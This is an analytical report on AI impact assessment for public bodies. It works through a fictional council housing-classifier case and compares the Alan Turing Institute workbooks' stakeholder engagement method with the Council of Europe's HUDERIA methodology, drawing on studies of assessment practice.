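The team reports that the model's test results are acceptable. It measures *accuracy* (the share of all classifications that are correct), *precision* (the share of sites classed as suitable that really are) and *recall* (the share of suitable sites that the model finds). All three measure agreement with labels based on the council's past decisions, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce those decisions, including any bias in them. The labels also don't record what happens after building starts, such as whether rents rise or a restaurant loses its lease.

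Precision on the test data may also be misleading, because half of the test sites are suitable, which is unlikely to be true of the whole borough. Suppose the model finds 90% of suitable sites and wrongly accepts 10% of unsuitable ones. On the test data, its precision would be 90%. But if only 50 of every 1,000 sites in the borough were suitable, the model would find 45 of them and wrongly accept 95 others, so its precision would be about 32%. Planners would have to reject about two out of every three suggestions, which is much more work than the test results imply.

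### Updating or deprovisioning

Once the model is in use, Alex reports that planning reviews are faster and development has increased. Residents report several harms:

- Terry says that new development is attracting wealthier people and pushing up rents.
- Ali says that a developer has applied to build on the community garden.
- Katherine has a new home adapted to her mobility needs, but the only leisure facility within two kilometres closed last year, and the model's data were out of date.
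- George says that landlords are refusing to renew leases because developers offer more than small businesses can match.

Participants connect each harm to a production or environmental factor. For Terry and Ali, the suggested answer is the meaning of "suitable", which promotes sites for developments that are at least half affordable. That answer misses the more direct cause of Ali's problem, which is that the team removed the green-space feature. The omission is odd because the authors' own description of a successful update includes putting the feature back.

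Participants then choose whether to update the model or *deprovision* it (take it out of use). The workbook provides an outcome for each choice.

| | Updating | Deprovisioning |
|---|---|---|
| What the council does | Updates the data regularly and restores the green-space feature, but keeps commercial buildings because policy allows their conversion | Stops using the model while it consults the public on affordable housing and limits on converting commercial buildings |
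| Housing | Development still meets the ten-year target | Development returns to its earlier pace, which puts the target at risk |
| Residents | Pleased with the smaller scale of development and the limit on building over green space | Happy to help define a new project, which may reuse the data and the model |
| Remaining problems | Rising prices, harm to local businesses and complaints about what counts as "affordable" | A slower supply of homes |

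The update solves the problems that came from the model or its data. It does little for George, whose problem comes from a planning policy, or for Terry, because a site classifier cannot control rents. The council also meets its target in the update scenario, with the green-space feature restored, so in this fictional borough the team did not need to remove it.

Deprovisioning gives residents more say, but people like Nick and Hayley would wait longer for a home. The exercise leaves out a middle option. The council could restore the green-space feature and limit the model to the first area while consulting on affordability and commercial sites.

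The case also shows that the workbook's general advice on deprovisioning is too narrow. The workbook suggests deprovisioning a system when its performance drops too low for retraining to fix. Mia reports strong performance, and the harms to Terry and George would remain even if every classification were correct. A council therefore needs grounds for withdrawing a system that works as intended, and would be wise to agree on them before launch.

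### Do impact assessments change decisions?

There appears to be no published evaluation of the SIA. In June 2025 the UK government published the Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), which the institute produced with Ministry of Justice staff. The booklet shows that a department is interested in the related engagement methods, but it is not a study of their effects.

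Johnson and Heidari studied similar impact assessments in a single 80-minute class in March 2023. They put 38 students into small teams, gave each team one of three existing templates, and had them assess an imaginary AI product. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The study had no comparison group or significance tests, and it measured only opinions, because the students had no real project to change or stop.

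In that study, five students named stereotyping as a top concern after the exercise, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which has a prompt about it. If people tend to notice the harms that a form mentions, having only one question about the planet could be a weakness of the SIA.

More recent work has also focused on the assessment process. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) compared methods across 15 workshops by having outside raters score the benefits, risks and mitigations that participants listed. The scores can show which method produces better lists, but not whether anyone acts on the lists. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases*, 21 Australian government agencies tested a draft tool between September and November 2024 to collect feedback for an improved version.

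An assessment in San José, California, is closer to the housing case. The city was testing technology to detect encampments and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* reports that many residents feared the city would use it to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. This is good evidence that talking to residents can uncover a concern about a system's purpose that no accuracy test would reveal. It is weaker evidence that talking to them changes decisions, because a city can hear a concern and still proceed.

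The best evidence on everyday practice comes from privacy impact assessments. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Several said organisations mostly carry out these assessments as an afterthought, when changes are harder to make. Of the 21 who discussed involving the people whose data a project uses, 11 said it rarely or never happened. Only 9 of 25 said they assessed trade-offs between values. Six interviewees said nobody reviewed the assessments once they were finished, but two described stopping a project or activity if the risks were too high.

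Wairimu and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and referrals, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. But the results are discouraging for the SIA. Many of these professionals work under a law that requires assessments for high-risk data processing, yet they often skip the steps the SIA depends on most: starting early, involving affected people, weighing values and repeating the review. A council that adopts the SIA voluntarily would need to set aside time and money for these steps.

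Other research examines why organisations abandoned AI projects. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Organisations had withdrawn 77 of them only after deployment, and ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions. Their survey of practitioners yielded 17 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system or, in the respondent's view, should have. Ethical concerns played a part in only 3 of these, while 14 involved development problems such as unsuitable data or poor performance.

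The contrast arises partly because a database of incidents mostly contains systems that caused public controversy. But it also suggests that practical problems stop many projects before the public hears of them. The SIA's opening questions about data, resources and alternatives may therefore do as much to prevent harmful systems as its longer list of questions about rights.

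## How the workbooks' methods relate to HUDERIA

The workbooks' method for engaging stakeholders is closely related to the one in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guidance on assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. Both public bodies and companies can use the guidance, which is voluntary.

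### A shared origin

The Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA a year after the first workbooks came out, but the documents suggest that both derive from an older text. Between 2019 and 2021, an ad hoc committee of the Council worked on the elements of a legal framework for AI. Its policy group mandated the Alan Turing Institute to draft an impact assessment, according to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

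Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) set out the institute's proposal in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, which they submitted in September 2021 and posted on arXiv in 2022. The proposal contains a stakeholder engagement process with a stakeholder analysis, a positionality reflection, engagement objectives and engagement methods. It also has a template for a Project Summary Report and a plan for repeating the assessment when the system or its surroundings change. All of these reappear in the workbooks.

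The workbooks then turned this material into training for civil servants, while the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence produced its own version, the HUDERIA Methodology, and adopted it on 28 November 2024. The workbooks may have had some influence on that version, since Leslie worked on both the workbooks and the original proposal. But similar wording does not prove it, because the wording in both could have come from the proposal.

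The proposal and the Council's reports of its committee meetings in November 2025 and April 2026 give no reason to credit Antonella Perini with any part of HUDERIA, though she may have helped in ways they don't record. David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell, Morgan Briggs and Cami Rincon wrote the proposal, and the meeting reports mention contributions from Briggs and Leslie but not from Perini.

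The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the Methodology on 26 February 2025. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds supporting resources and gives 25 February 2026 as their approval date. But in the formal decision of that day, the Council's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies only "took note of" the resources. The difference matters little in practice because the guidance is non-binding either way.

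The final version of HUDERIA is less prescriptive than the proposal by Leslie, Burr and colleagues, which was meant to help organisations comply with a binding legal framework. The proposal's risk questionnaire would have automatically generated a report directing a team to specific actions, whereas HUDERIA's users choose how to turn answers into actions. The proposal also ended with an *assurance case*, which HUDERIA does not have. This was a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the team had met its goals.

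### The four elements

HUDERIA begins with Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA). The team describes the system and the people it may affect, much as in the workbooks' scoping step, and then looks for *risk factors*, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. They may concern the system's data and design, the sector where it will operate, or how people will use it.

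The COBRA resources contain questions and examples for this step. For instance, a team can judge how many people a system could affect by comparing it with a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees, a tool that sorts about 10,000 job applicants a year, or a digital identity platform for more than 50 million people.

The team then maps possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and finishes COBRA with *triage*, where it decides how much further work the system needs. If harm is unlikely or insignificant, the team can stop the assessment. It can also decide not to build the system if the risks outweigh the benefits or the system is incompatible with human rights. Otherwise, it continues with whichever of the remaining elements it considers appropriate.

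Triage includes "zero questions" about whether AI suits the problem, whether existing tools would do better, and whether the data and resources are good enough. These questions closely resemble the opening questions of the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA).

The other three elements are a Stakeholder Engagement Process (SEP), a detailed risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. In the plan, the team chooses among four responses to each harm, in order of preference: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their earlier situation, or compensate them. Where appropriate, the team explains how people can obtain a remedy.

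### Five steps or three

HUDERIA's SEP has five steps and the workbooks' SEP has three, but most of the difference lies in how they divide the work.

| Task | Workbooks' SEP | HUDERIA's SEP |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the project | Step 1 | Before the SEP, in COBRA |
| Analyse stakeholders | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| Reflect on positionality | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Set an engagement objective | Step 3 | Step 3 |
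| Choose an engagement method | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| Carry out the engagement | After the SEP, mainly through the SIA | Step 5 |

The workbooks most closely resemble HUDERIA in the positionality reflection. HUDERIA's users consider how far their characteristics, background, team and institution are "sources of power and advantage or sources of marginalisation and disadvantage". They then consider how this influences their ability to identify and understand the people affected and the system's possible impacts. Council teams using the workbooks consider the same two questions, in almost the same words.

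HUDERIA is somewhat clearer about salience. Like the workbooks, it covers both people who may affect a system and people the system may affect. But it also lists people whose views a team should consider including: those who are at disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable to harm, or have little ability to influence the system. The workbooks leave similar criteria to an exercise. A team that followed HUDERIA's list would be less likely to rank Tom, the landlord, above his tenants.

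#### Who decides whether to engage?

The workbooks treat involving stakeholders as important in every project, even if a low-risk one needs only a published notice. Under HUDERIA, a team can decide whether to run the SEP at all. The Council presents engagement mainly as a way to get better information for the next element, though it also mentions trust and transparency.

In HUDERIA, as in the workbooks, the team rates the risk before it hears from anyone outside, but a mistake in that rating can have more serious consequences. A team that missed a serious harm would still have to complete an SIA under the workbooks, while under HUDERIA the same mistake could end the whole process at triage. The Council recommends a multidisciplinary team and suggests bringing in outside experts, such as human rights lawyers, when the risks call for it, but neither helps much if the team has already concluded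 that there are no risks worth discussing.

HUDERIA also has no published equivalent yet of the workbooks' scale from Inform to Empower. Its criteria for good engagement include "empowerment", but this means making engagement accessible and building people's capacity to take part, not letting them decide. A council could therefore meet this criterion by providing an interpreter and a briefing while still making every decision itself.

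### Values, rights and ratings

The workbooks' four SUM Values cover almost anything people might care about in a project, and teams weigh them against one another through discussion. HUDERIA's subject is narrower and has more legal weight. A team can reasonably settle a conflict between faster housebuilding and neighbours' trust either way, but if it finds that a system is incompatible with human rights, HUDERIA gives it a reason to abandon the system, however large the benefits.

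The two methods also differ in how a team describes a harm. In the SIA, it answers open questions in prose. In HUDERIA, it assesses each possible harm on four variables:

- **Scale**: how serious the harm would be for the people who suffer it.
- **Scope**: how many people it would affect and for how long, including how much of a vulnerable group would be exposed.
- **Reversibility**: how far people could return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one, and how much effort that would take.
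- **Probability**: how likely the harm is.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up *severity*. HUDERIA has no formula for combining them. Users may choose a numerical score, a risk matrix or a set of rules, and their choice can change the result. Suppose a team rates a harm from 1 to 4 on each factor and gives it 2 for scale, 1 for scope and 4 for reversibility, where 4 means that nobody could undo it. The average is about 2.3, so the harm looks moderate. If the team's rule is to use the highest rating, the same harm gets a 4 and goes to the top of the list.

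The Council partly anticipates this problem by suggesting that any method for combining the variables should account for both grave harms to a few people and lesser harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it draws attention to widespread and long-lasting effects. But a team still has to choose its own thresholds, and it could choose ones that suit the project.

### Reviewing the assessment

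The workbooks and HUDERIA both require a team to revisit its assessment, for nearly the same reasons. The workbooks' production factors correspond to what HUDERIA calls "production, implementation and deployment factors", and their environmental factors to its "real-world environment factors". Both include new policies, different ways of recording data and shifts in behaviour among these factors.

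The Council of Europe extends the first group to include security vulnerabilities, changes in procurement, and events that have led to harm. These additions are useful for a council that buys its model from a supplier, because an update or a security flaw may change the system without the council's own team deciding to change it. HUDERIA's review also leads back to the mitigation plan, so a team that finds a new harm should plan a response to it as well as record it.

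Like the workbooks, HUDERIA has no fixed interval between reviews. Its users set their own triggers and thresholds, with the general advice to review more often when circumstances change quickly. In the workbooks' template, by contrast, the team sets a date for the next assessment.

### The community garden in both methods

The housing case can be used to compare the two records. In it, a developer applies to build on the garden that Ali helps to run, after the council's team has removed the feature that steered its model away from green space. The entries below are illustrative. The workbooks contain no completed assessment of the garden in this form, and the Council of Europe has not assessed the case.

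| | Workbooks | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Ali, the other volunteers and people who use the garden | The same people |
| What could they lose? | A meeting place (Connect) and green space that supports their wellbeing (Care) | Possibly their ability to take part in community life, or some protection for their health |
| How serious is it? | A written account, with no rating | Moderate scale, small scope with high exposure, and very low reversibility once flats are built |
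| How likely is it? | A new concern in the development-phase SIA, after the team removes the feature | Low at first, and higher after the team removes the feature |
| What should the council do? | Discuss the conflict with the need for homes, and record a decision | Avoid the harm by keeping the feature, or reduce it by excluding known gardens. Failing that, provide another plot |
| How can Ali object? | Through the engagement the team has chosen and the council's planning consultation | Through the same channels, and any remedy in the mitigation plan |

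HUDERIA's record would be more useful when the team considers removing the feature. Building flats would make the loss practically permanent, and a separate entry for reversibility would make this hard to miss. HUDERIA's four responses also start with avoiding the harm, so a team that chose to monitor the problem instead, as the fictional team does, would have to explain why. It could still describe monitoring as a way of reducing the harm, but a reader of the plan could challenge that.

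A team using the workbooks is more likely to record the garden than one using HUDERIA. The garden is a meeting place and a green space, so it clearly falls under the SUM Values Connect and Care, but a team looking for human rights violations might not think of it. HUDERIA's assessment includes a question about wider effects on the environment and public health, but a team that judged the garden insignificant at triage would never reach that question. A council could avoid both problems by using the SUM Values to find harms and HUDERIA's variables to rate them.

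### Flexible or weak?

There is a good case for leaving so much to users. The Council wants HUDERIA to work for companies and governments in many countries, alongside their own laws and the assessments they already carry out, such as those under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework and the fundamental rights assessments under the EU's AI Act. A compulsory sequence could force an organisation to do the same work twice. Triage also spares small projects an assessment that would take longer than building the system.

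The Council of Europe also has a Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Participating states must meet the treaty's baseline for managing risks and impacts, but they may use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose something else to do so. The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

The drawback is that an organisation can do very little and still say that it used HUDERIA. It may change the order of the elements or apply only some of them, and engagement and remedies are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The Council of Europe also states that the supporting resources are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards, so an outsider would have little basis for showing that a company had applied them badly.

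Professionals often skip steps in privacy assessments even under a legal duty, which suggests that they will skip optional steps more often. The workbooks are also voluntary, so they have no more legal force than HUDERIA. Their advantage is that a team following them literally has to consider how to involve people and record its reasons, whereas HUDERIA allows a team to leave engagement out. A government that adopted HUDERIA could remove much of this weakness by making the SEP compulsory for systems above a certain level of risk.

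### Pilots and missing parts

The public record shows more effort to train people in HUDERIA than in the workbooks, but there is still little evidence of what HUDERIA achieves. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) describes a three-day HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025, with about 90 participants from justice ministries, data protection authorities, parliaments and other bodies. Initial feedback was positive. At a pilot workshop on cybercrime in Bucharest that September, participants practised on a case study. Neither event tested the method on a system that anyone planned to use.

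Ukraine provides a more realistic test, as its government runs a *sandbox*, a programme in which start-ups develop AI and blockchain products with advice from experts and regulators. *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that the programme's legal audit includes an in-depth human rights assessment using HUDERIA. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* calls the project the first large-scale national application of the method.

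The Council's account of a November 2025 presentation on the pilot gives neither the number of products that changed nor the harms the assessments found. In *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution*, the Ukrainian ministry promises the government a comprehensive report by the end of 2026, which may provide more detail. Even a favourable report would not show how HUDERIA works in a local council's planning department, where the people affected are residents rather than a start-up's customers.

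Several organisations that applied for observer status with the Council's new technology committee in April 2026 described HUDERIA as a model they "use, implement, or draw inspiration from". That could mean anything from carrying out a full assessment to borrowing an idea, and the applicants had a reason to speak well of the Council's work.

HUDERIA is also unfinished. The missing part, its detailed resources for stakeholder engagement, is the one closest to the workbooks. The April 2026 edition lists these resources as still to be developed and adopted that year. They are to include questions for judging salience, factors for deciding the level of engagement, and examples of methods.

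The new committee discussed a draft at its meeting on 15–17 April 2026, with Leslie as an invited expert. According to the Council of Europe, members appreciated the approach but asked for more attention to people a system affects indirectly, and for stakeholder feedback at every stage. Some also wanted more material specific to AI. The committee did not adopt the draft. It invited written comments by 29 May and decided to examine a revised version by written procedure.

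The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists the committee's next full meeting for 21–23 October 2026 but gives no outcome, and there appears to be no public announcement that the committee has adopted the engagement resources. Until the committee adopts them, a team that chooses to run HUDERIA's SEP will have to look elsewhere for detailed advice on how much say to give people and how to involve them. The workbooks contain such advice, and it fits HUDERIA's steps with few changes.
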